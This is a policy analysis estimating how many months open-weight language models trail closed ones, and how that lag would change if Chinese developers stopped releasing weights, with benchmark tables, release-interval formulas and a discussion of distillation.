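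In April 2026 Tencent released a preview of its language model Hy3 with similar geographic limits. In July it published the full version under Apache 2.0, which has no such limits. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reported that the old terms had hindered adoption, and on Hugging Face a user in the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback. Tencent dropped the limits only weeks before the Commission could start issuing fines. If fear of enforcement had been the main reason for them, Tencent would more likely have kept them.

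The Act may even have made the new licence slightly more attractive. Hy3 has 21 billion active parameters, so Tencent would have needed about 79 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. With a fully open licence, Tencent probably has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary. Hy3 is therefore weak evidence of what Tencent would do with a model that had to meet all the Act's duties.

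Tencent has not removed the exclusion from all its licences. IntuitionLabs compared licences in September 2026 and found that the company's current Hunyuan licence still excluded the same three territories. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent published the weights of Hy4, the larger flagship, on 20 November. Hy4 would be a better test of the company's attitude to the Act because it may be close to the threshold.

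None of the four leading developers is known to have excluded Europe from a 2026 flagship with public weights. The special licence conditions on Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 depend on a company's business and revenue, wherever it is based, and DeepSeek's MIT licence has no territorial limits. Moonshot published K3 six days before enforcement began, and Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max ten days after. Both models were probably over the threshold, so the stricter duties did not stop either company from licensing its weights to Europeans.

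The developers made these decisions before the AI Office had sent its first formal requests, so they may not have known how much work compliance would involve. Moonshot and Alibaba could still exclude Europe from their next licences, but Europeans would keep their existing rights to K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

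## How far behind open models are now

If leading developers stopped releasing their best open models, the damage would depend partly on how close open models are to the best closed ones. In early December 2026, the best open models trailed by about three months on one general measure. Estimates of the gap in hacking ability, made between July and October, ranged from four to seven months. Testers use quite different methods for these estimates, so a difference of a month or two between them may mean very little.

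### How to calculate a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, worked out the lag for 3 December. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose an index that gives every model a single score. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis.
2. For each past date, find the highest score of any closed model that the public could use by then.
3. Find the first date on which that record matched the open-weight model's score.
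4. Count the days from that date to the day of the comparison.

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

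Kimi's lag was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and it grew by 29 days over the next 29 days. The date when a closed model first reached 337 is fixed, so the lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, even if closed developers release nothing. The lag at release also depends on which release date is used. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot opened its paid service.

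The lag therefore drops when a strong open-weight model comes out and then climbs until the next one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on 27 July 2026. Without a better open model, the lag would have reached 194 days by 3 November, the day before K3.1 Pro replaced it. Lags on release days are the low points, so they understate how far behind open models usually are. They also show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

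### From test results to a single score

The Progress Index is based on item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. Exam designers use this technique to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, uses a simple version of it. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

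p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar framework, which can compare models that were never given the same tests.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. It gave the model 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

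### General ability

Raschka's figure describes one day, whereas Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model available with past closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its own scale built from many benchmarks. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

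When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the testing organisation METR, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. If that relationship still held in 2026, a gap of 8 points would mean that closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open models can.

Epoch's estimate of four months and Raschka's of three are less comparable than they look because they count from different dates. Raschka counts from the day a closed model first reached the open model's level, while Epoch counts from the last day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Suppose a closed model reached Kimi's level on 1 September and a clearly better one appeared on 1 October. On 3 December, Raschka's method would give a gap of 93 days, and Epoch's, counting from 30 September, would give 64.

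Epoch also allows for uncertainty in the scores by recalculating them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as having plausibly caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average lag would grow from four months to six. The improvement between spring and December may therefore be larger than the difference between the two headline figures.

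A third estimate falls within the same range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted its model to the scores of 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

### Hacking ability

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking ability separately in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart, and a few "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the ranges. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests.

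AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. They may also measure something besides hacking skill. A model that stops halfway through an attack may not know how to exploit the next computer, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

CAISI also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability about four months behind, level with Claude Opus 4.6. In September, it put GLM-5.3 about four months behind too. In October, Epoch AI used a hacking version of its index and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The later publication date may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the choice of tests and how the gap is counted.

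Kimi K3's lag has no comparable estimate in months. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few of their evaluations on it, and their overall score for it is based on one benchmark, so the score has a wide margin of error. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

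K3's general results were much better. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its Intelligence Index that month, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A general lag is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an open model is, and a lag in hacking is little help in predicting how useful the model would be to an ordinary business.

These tests also don't account for price. AISI gave each model the same token limit, but a full run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could give an open model many more attempts, which would narrow the gap unless the model got stuck at the same step every time.

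### Public and private tests

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can practise on public tests, and the questions may end up in their training data. The analysis measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart.

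DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest single case. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and got eight months. Some of its scores show where the difference came from:

| Benchmark | Skill | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition maths | Public | 97% | 92% |
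| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 32% (estimated) | 46% |
| PortBench | Translating programs between languages | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

The DeepSeek model did well on the public tests of maths and science and badly on the two tests that were not public. But it did badly on the public hacking puzzles too, so leaked questions cannot fully explain the uneven results. Some skills are harder to catch up on. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that asked models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A tester who used mainly maths questions would find almost no lag, partly because nearly every strong model now gets almost all of them right.

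Private tests can exaggerate the gap as well. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host with faulty software can make a model perform worse than it should. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developer's scores.

### Models the public cannot use

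All these lags are measured against closed models that have been publicly tested, and closed developers sometimes have better ones, as Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks. GPT-5.5, the best public model in the test, scored 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, scored 57%. GLM-5.2 was therefore 20 percentage points behind the best public model but 36 behind Mythos Preview.

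Chinese developers also have models that do not count towards the open frontier, such as Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4. If either is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers are closer to the closed frontier than the open-weight lag suggests.

### Whether one set of tests can cover every period

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and models that act as agents. For each era, they ran the leading models on benchmarks from that time. They think it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for every period. A benchmark separates the models of its time, but it stops being informative once developers have improved on it so much that most models score near the top.

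They found that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer makes a discovery and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. Open models matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time it had taken in the era before.

Three eras give only two halvings, which is little evidence for a trend. Matching the first model of an era is also different from matching the current frontier, because closed models keep improving. Open models can catch up with the first reasoning model faster than they caught up with the first models of earlier eras, while their lag behind the frontier stays at three or four months.

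Statistical indexes partly address their objection. When a test becomes too easy, an index can add a harder one and use models that took both tests to put the scores on a common scale. But an index still reduces a model's abilities to one number, so if models in a new era gain a new kind of skill, such as working alone for hours, their scores will depend on how many tests of that skill the index includes.

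Readers also have to check which index a score comes from. Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its Intelligence Index from time to time, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower on it than the weaker K3 had. Raschka used the Progress Index to avoid this problem.

### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin (2026) forecast in *Prediction* that the gap would close around 3 December 2026. The forecast extended a straight line through the lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024.

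Dborin did not trust the result and repeated the exercise on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag was almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. Open models' lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but it grew moderately on most of the other measures.

In October, the projection that the gap would close looked surprisingly good. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro launched only three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. But the closed developers then released better models, and by early December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the date the gap was projected to close.

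Raschka's figure of three months is between the forecast of zero and the flat average of almost five, slightly closer to the average, though it is based on a different index. Dborin's breakdown suggests why the forecast was wrong. Much of the earlier narrowing came from coding, where by June open models had only a month or two left to make up. To reach zero overall, they would also have had to catch up in the areas where they were falling further behind.

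## How much further behind they would fall under each trigger

If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing weights on 3 December 2026, the open frontier would probably slip from three months behind to six or seven by the spring of 2027 and stay there. This and the other projections here are original estimates, except for a few from named sources. All of them are rough, and a different assumption could easily move one by a month or two.

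### If all Chinese developers stopped

The calculation removes the developers that stop and works out the lag from those that remain. It keeps every model that the departing developers have already published, because people can go on using their copies. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. If all the Chinese developers had stopped that day, three things would follow:

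1. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open-weight model for a while. With nothing better coming out, the lag would grow by one day every day.
2. A closed model first reached Kimi's level on 1 September 2026. If American open-weight models stayed 177 days behind, they would reach that level on 25 February 2027.
3. By then the lag would be 177 days, or 84 more than at the start. From that point on, American models would set the open frontier.

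The lag would then move up and down, mostly above 177 days. Raschka measured Ergo's lag when the model was only two days old, so it was close to its low point. Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay in the lead until an American developer published something better. If that took until 1 June 2027, the lag would peak at 273 days, about nine months, before dropping back to around 175.

Organisations that already refuse Chinese models would notice no difference, since they have the American lag now. An American federal agency is one example.

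The result depends heavily on when the releases stop. Among the models available in late May 2026 that Epoch AI scored, the best American open-weight model was apparently still gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8 points. OpenAI's closed o3-mini had passed that level on 31 January 2025, so the American lag was at least 482 days. The best Chinese open model, Kimi K2.6, had 151.6 points, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed on 18 November 2025. If the Chinese developers had stopped on 28 May 2026, the best open model would have started out 191 days behind. If American open models had stayed as far behind as they were, that lag would have risen to nearly 16 months by March 2027.

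Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, which cut the American lag by more than half on Raschka's measure. (Raschka and Epoch use different indexes, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.) The assumption that the lag would stay constant failed badly over the previous six months, and it could fail again over the next six, with the lag either shrinking or growing.

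The December result also depends on a single company. Amazon (2026) published results for its own model, Ergo, and seven other open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. Apart from Ergo and the Chinese models, none was clearly better than Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral. If Amazon did not release a successor to Ergo, the open frontier after a Chinese closure would soon depend on Mistral or a weaker American model.

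On Amazon's private tests, however, Ergo already beats Kimi K3.1 Pro. It solved 65.4% of a set of software tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses, compared with 58.6% for Kimi. A company with similar work might lose nothing if the Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models. But Amazon chose those tasks. On a public test of scientific computing work, Kimi scored 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%, and Kimi was ahead on eight of the 12 benchmarks overall.

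### How the release interval changes the lag

Some triggers would slow releases instead of ending them. The effect is easy to calculate if one developer sets the open frontier and publishes at regular intervals. The lag climbs steadily between releases, so its average is halfway between the lowest and highest points:

average lag = lag on release day + half the interval

If the interval between releases grows from six months to twelve, half the interval grows from three months to six, so the average lag increases by three months. Each of the developer's models is still as close to the frontier on its release day as before, but users wait longer for it.

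The wait for the next model is shorter when several developers release them. If their models are equally good and their releases are evenly spaced, the average wait is the time between one developer's releases divided by twice the number of developers. In practice, developers don't coordinate. If their release dates are unrelated, the average wait is that same interval divided by one more than the number of developers.

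| Developers at the open frontier | Added lag when each goes from 6 to 12 months, evenly spaced | Added lag, unrelated dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 0.75 months | 1.2 months |

Developers that release at the same time help users less, so three that release together count as little more than one in this formula. In April 2026, the three leading open-weight models came out within one week, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Moonshot's and Xiaomi's models tied at 54 points, and DeepSeek's scored 52.

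The formula fits past releases reasonably well. In early 2026, Interconnects observed that a much-discussed open model appeared every four to six months and that the gap was steady at about six months. If six months was the average gap, the formula gives a release-day lag of three to four months. Raschka measured a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3 that summer.

Smaller improvements come more often. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) tracked 324 open models up to June 2026. Of these, 23 had set a new record for open models on the Artificial Analysis index. Even if those releases went back to the start of 2023, one came about every two months on average. The lag on release day ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, so it varied far more than the wait between releases did.

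### Estimates for each trigger

The table starts from 3 December 2026 and gives the average lag to expect around June and December 2027, rounded to the nearest month in most rows. The lag on any particular day could be a few months higher or lower, depending on how recently someone released a strong model.

| Trigger | Who stops | Who remains | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
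| No change | Nobody | Everyone | 4 months | 4 months |
| Two-week safety delay | Nobody | Everyone, two weeks later | 4–5 months | 4–5 months |
| One developer turns commercial | Moonshot | All other developers | 5 months | 5 months |
| Chip rules slow releases | Nobody | Everyone, but with Chinese models half as often | 6 months | 6 months |
| European withholding | Chinese developers, in the EU only | American and European developers | 7 months in the EU, 4 elsewhere | 7 months in the EU, 4 elsewhere |
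| Beijing bars all releases | All Chinese developers | American and European developers | 7 months | 7 months |
| Bans in both countries | All Chinese and American developers | Mistral and others elsewhere | 8 months | 9 months |
| Fixed capability ceiling | Everyone, for models better than Kimi K3.1 Pro | Everyone, for weaker models | 9 months | 15 months |

**If nothing changes**, the best open-weight model would be about 130 days behind on average. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, an average of about 80. The two releases were 100 days apart, and a model falls one more day behind for each day until the next release, which adds an average of 50 days. This estimate ignores a Xiaomi model that briefly led another index in October, so it may be slightly too high.

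**Two-week safety delay.** Delaying every release by two weeks adds two weeks to the lag, and the lag doesn't grow with each release. Z.ai's pause over GLM-5.3 was this kind of delay. A developer would have to hold back each model for about three months to set the open frontier back as much as a complete Chinese ban would.

**One developer turns commercial.** The other developers are usually close behind. In August, GLM-5.3 matched the general score of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its weights came out four weeks after K3's. Without K3, users would have waited four more weeks for a model with that score, so the estimate adds one month. The estimate assumes that Moonshot is the developer that leaves, because its model led in December. Alibaba had already closed its flagship, so a decision to keep it closed would change very little. A second departure would add more delay than the first, since fewer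 rivals would be left to release a comparable model. As more developers left, the delay would approach that of a Chinese ban.

**Chip rules.** The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all its overseas computing. The estimate applies the same doubling to the whole open frontier, so the time between improvements rises from 100 days to 200. It also assumes that each new model is still about 80 days behind on release. This assumption favors open developers, because a developer with fewer chips will probably also train weaker models.

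**European withholding.** If Chinese developers excluded the EU from their future licences, lawful users there could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro but would depend on American and European developers for new models, as everyone would after a ban by Beijing. If American developers excluded the EU too, its users would be in the same position as if China and the United States had both imposed bans.

**Beijing bars all releases.** American open-weight models are already 175 days behind when they are released. If a better one comes out every three months, the wait between releases adds about 45 days on average, making the average lag just over seven months. The six-month lag in the main example applies shortly after a new American release.

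**Bans in both countries.** Raschka gives no figure for Mistral Large 4, but Amazon's results allow a rough comparison. Mistral Large 4 beat GPT-5.5 on eight of 12 benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.8 on six. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before Kimi K3's launch, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which puts its release on 28 May. Mistral's weights were public around the end of October, so its model was five to six months behind on release. A company working alone will probably leave longer gaps between models. With six months between releases, the average lag would be almost nine months.

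**Fixed capability ceiling.** If every developer refused to publish anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would grow by one day every day, reaching 275 days on 3 June 2027 and 458 on 3 December 2027. A higher ceiling would only postpone this. If the ceiling were the level of Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model in early December, open models could keep improving for some months. But the lag would still be at least a year by December 2027, because Fable 5.2 would be at least a year old.

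Kimi K3.1 Pro will stay available, so the last row also shows the longest lag any trigger could cause by those dates, even if every developer in the world stopped publishing.

A ceiling would have this effect only if every developer respected it. If only one company followed its own threshold, the effect would resemble one developer turning commercial. A limit that moves with other companies' models, such as Moonshot's aim of not extending the cyber frontier, would let the open frontier keep rising.

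The table has no row for a misuse incident because the effect would depend on who responded. A Chinese order after an attack in China would have the same effect as any other order from Beijing. An American ban alone would remove Ergo and Muse Spark Open, which would make little difference while better Chinese models were available.

Scaling01 estimates that the length of software engineering tasks a model can complete doubles about every four months. If that pace holds, closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as open ones can with a four-month lag, more than three times as long with a seven-month lag, and about 13 times as long with a 15-month lag. Under a fixed ceiling, a closed model might complete two weeks of a programmer's work while the best open model could manage about a day's.

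### How much developers depend on one another

These estimates treat each developer as if it made progress on its own, but many Western companies build on Chinese weights. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a chain in which Chinese developers allegedly extract capabilities from American closed models and publish open weights, which Western companies then lawfully post-train. In the investment firm's view, Western developers lack a direct and lawful way to learn from American closed models.

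Other companies can use a strong model as a base for further training or as a teacher for distillation. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, a company that adapts Kimi or Qwen could still use the last published version, but it would have no newer one to adopt. A company with its own base model could keep using the old Chinese model as a teacher, but that teacher would become less useful as the company's own models caught up with it.

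The loss would slow American open developers' progress. If their models improved 10% more slowly while closed models kept their pace, the lag would grow by 37 days over a year. If they improved 25% more slowly, it would grow by 91 days, and the estimate for a Chinese ban would rise from seven months to ten after a year. No one has measured how much of American open developers' progress comes from Chinese models. The effect is probably small for a company that can pay for its own training data and large for a start-up that fine-tunes other people's weights.

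Chinese developers also depend on American models, partly because they have so little computing power of their own. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra. Both Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's October model benefited, according to the Thai news site RYT9's summary of the report. The companies had not commented. Astra came out in early September and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, so Moonshot would have had about seven weeks to use Astra.

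The number of questions a company has sent to an American model is a poor guide to how much it gained. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* collects Anthropic's allegations about the use of Claude:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

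The figures cover different periods and come from a competitor. But if they are roughly right, Moonshot built the best open model with about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba used. SCSP, an American policy organisation that wants stronger protection against distillation, accepts that benchmark scores can't be used to tell what Chinese developers copied from what they worked out themselves.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from someone at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models, argues that people overrate distillation. It says that distilled examples mostly give a model a good starting point, and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Chinese developers could also pay local experts to write the examples. If this is right, an end to distillation would cost Chinese developers money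 and delay them somewhat, but it wouldn't leave them permanently far behind.

Distillation has not ended. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers turned to Google's newest models after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences. One American company with weaker defences may be enough to keep the practice going.

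### Improving weights that are already public

The main example assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay unchanged after Moonshot stopped releasing its best models. But people could keep training it, and recent models show how much that can improve a model.

Kimi K3 matched the best closed models of 23 April 2026, and K3.1 Pro matched those of 1 September. Moonshot therefore covered 131 days of closed-model progress in the 100 days between the two releases, using the same base model. Z.ai also kept the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which it released about two months apart. American government testers put both about four months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, so post-training alone was enough for Z.ai to keep pace.

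Outsiders would probably do worse than Moonshot, but even at half its speed they would make up about two thirds of a day of closed progress each day, so the lag would grow by only a third of a day. After a Chinese closure, the lag would then reach the American level of 177 days in early August 2027 instead of late February.

There are good reasons to expect less than that. Moonshot does not publish all of its training tasks and software. It may have used Astra as a teacher, and an American company that openly did the same would risk a dispute with OpenAI. The easiest improvements also probably come in the first round of extra training on a base model. An American or European cloud company could afford the work but might prefer to spend the money on its own model, which wouldn't require an agreement with Moonshot.

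Post-training would also help Chinese developers that are short of chips. If they filled the longer gaps between major models with releases like K3.1 Pro, the lag under the chip rules might stay closer to five months than six. Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.4, but the model's weights were not public in early December.

A capability ceiling would also be less reliable than the table suggests. Even if a developer withheld every model above the limit, other people could train the older models it had already released past that limit. Those models would shorten the lag for everyone, including people who want better hacking tools.

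### If closed models speed up or slow down

A lag measured in days also depends on how fast the closed frontier moves. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, similar to a 40% increase in the growth rate of METR's time horizons in October 2024.

A similar acceleration in December 2026 would not affect the lag until late May 2027, because American open-weight models would spend the first 177 days reaching levels that closed models had passed before it began. After that, they would have to reach levels that closed models had passed at the faster pace. If they kept to their old speed, the lag would grow by about 54 days by December 2027, and the estimate for a Chinese ban would rise from seven months to nine. The difference in ability would grow from the first day, however, so the lag would at first understate how far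 behind open models were.

A slowdown is harder to model. If American companies agreed to develop their closed models more slowly, open developers might not catch up, because their own progress could slow too. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that Chinese capabilities come partly from Chinese talent, data and computing, and partly from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. A slowdown would reduce the help that Chinese developers get from new American models, so they would progress more slowly as well. mtslive's *America First* makes the same argument about open models from the rest of the world.

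Neither piece reliably separates home-grown progress from progress that depends on American models. If most of the progress is home-grown, a slowdown of a few months would nearly close the gap. If most of it depends on American models, open models would stay behind, though they could still catch up with whatever the American companies had already released.

### Comparison with published estimates

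In the best-known published estimate, DeepSeek's researchers put the figure for Chinese models at nine months if distillation stopped completely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same figure as an upper limit in its headline.

That figure covers only Chinese models, not the best open-weight models from any country. If Chinese models fell nine months behind and American open models stayed about seven months behind, American models would become the best open-weight models. Someone willing to use any open-weight model would then be about three months further behind than if nothing had changed, roughly the same loss as under a complete ban by Beijing. This assumes that having weaker Chinese models to learn from would not slow American open developers.

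The interval formula gives a similar number for Moonshot. A model that is 80 days behind at release and isn't replaced for a year trails by almost nine months on average. The DeepSeek researchers estimated the effect of weaker training data, while the formula covers only the wait between releases, so the two effects could add up. A developer affected by both might trail by a year on average.

The three-month Chinese lag in December 2026 appears to have been unusually short. Epoch AI found in an earlier comparison that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If Chinese models returned to that average, they would be no closer to the frontier than American open models are now, and other users would lose very little if Chinese developers stopped releasing them.

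The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. If this extra lag were the same for every developer, it would add four months to most rows of the table. It would not change how much further behind open models would fall without the Chinese developers, because that depends only on the difference between Chinese and American open models. But Ergo's better results on Amazon's private tests suggest that the extra lag varies by developer.

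Commercial trouble may take longer to affect a developer's models than the table implies. Lambert, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), expected Chinese open-weight developers to have funding difficulties as early as late 2026, and thought the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. A company that ran short of money in December 2026 could still publish a strong model in the spring, because it would already have paid for most of the training.

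## Whether other Chinese developers would take over

If a leading developer stopped publishing its best models, several other Chinese companies could take its place. Whether they did would depend mostly on why it stopped. An order from the Chinese government would bind every Chinese developer. If the company stopped in order to make money, its rivals would still be free to publish and would gain the attention it used to get.

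### Stopping together or one at a time

In late November 2026, eight Chinese developers other than Alibaba had a strong model with public weights. If each had a 50% chance of deciding within a year, for its own reasons, to stop releasing weights, the chance that all eight would stop would be only about 0.4%. Adding a 10% chance that Beijing orders everyone to stop raises that to just over 10%. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for most plausible numbers. Although any single company is more likely to stop for commercial reasons, nearly all the risk of losing every Chinese release comes from causes the companies share.

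Commercial closures are also partly linked. A fall in technology shares would press several developers at once to earn more. The American chip rule also applies to any company headquartered in China, so Tencent and Xiaomi face the same limits as Moonshot. But such pressures would probably affect each company at a different time.

Even a state order might leave some developers free to release their best models. One test in China's October draft covers models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is over that limit, and Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 would be too, but the best open models from Tencent, Xiaomi, Ant, StepFun and MiniMax have about a trillion parameters or fewer. If Beijing banned releases by size alone, those five companies could keep releasing models, but a ban based on capability would stop whichever of them took the lead.

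There was little sign of either in late November. On the 27th, People's Daily praised the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and wrote approvingly that a growing number of Chinese companies were publishing models.

### While Alibaba's best model was closed

Early 2026 offers a natural experiment, because Alibaba then sold its largest models only as a service while its rivals published theirs. Epoch AI scored the main models on its capability index:

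| Model | Release | Weights | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Public | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max preview | 20 April 2026 | Closed | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | Public | 146.6 | 143.9–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Public | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |

On the day Alibaba launched its closed preview, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher. People who wanted open weights therefore lost nothing measurable. The 1.4-point gap is tiny compared with the scores' uncertainty ranges, so it doesn't show which model was better. Even the range for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is almost five months older, overlaps Kimi K2.6's.

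The experiment is also weak evidence of how rivals respond when a leader withdraws. At that point Alibaba had never published a Max model, so nobody had to replace one. Moonshot and Z.ai would presumably have released the same models whatever Alibaba did.

Other developers have often taken the lead even when the leaders had not stopped releasing their models. *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reports that in late 2025 MiniMax-M2 set a new high for open models on the Artificial Analysis index with 61 points, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 57 and Kimi K2 at 50. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai had the top open score in early 2026, but Epoch AI scored GLM-5 below the slightly older Kimi K2.5. Xiaomi tied with Moonshot in April and took the lead alone on 21 September, eight weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3. So four developers held or shared the open lead in about a year, and two of them, MiniMax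 and Xiaomi, are not usually listed among the leaders.

Another test came in November, when Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max. A replacement was in effect already available, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for 12 days. Alibaba said its model beat Kimi on coding benchmarks, but Stan reported that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 to Kimi's 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line. Qwen4-Max led on four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum. Tencent published Hy4 four days after Alibaba's launch, although it had announced that release beforehand.

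Neither episode tests what would happen if Moonshot withdrew, and by late 2026 that would matter far more.

### The next group of developers

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives scores on its Progress Index for five of the eight companies most often named as possible successors. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score, 341.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Score | Points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro | Main source of money |
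|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | 327 | 14 | Games, advertising, cloud |
| Ant | Ling 3.1 Flash | 322 | 19 | Payments and finance |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 321 | 20 | Phones, appliances, cars |
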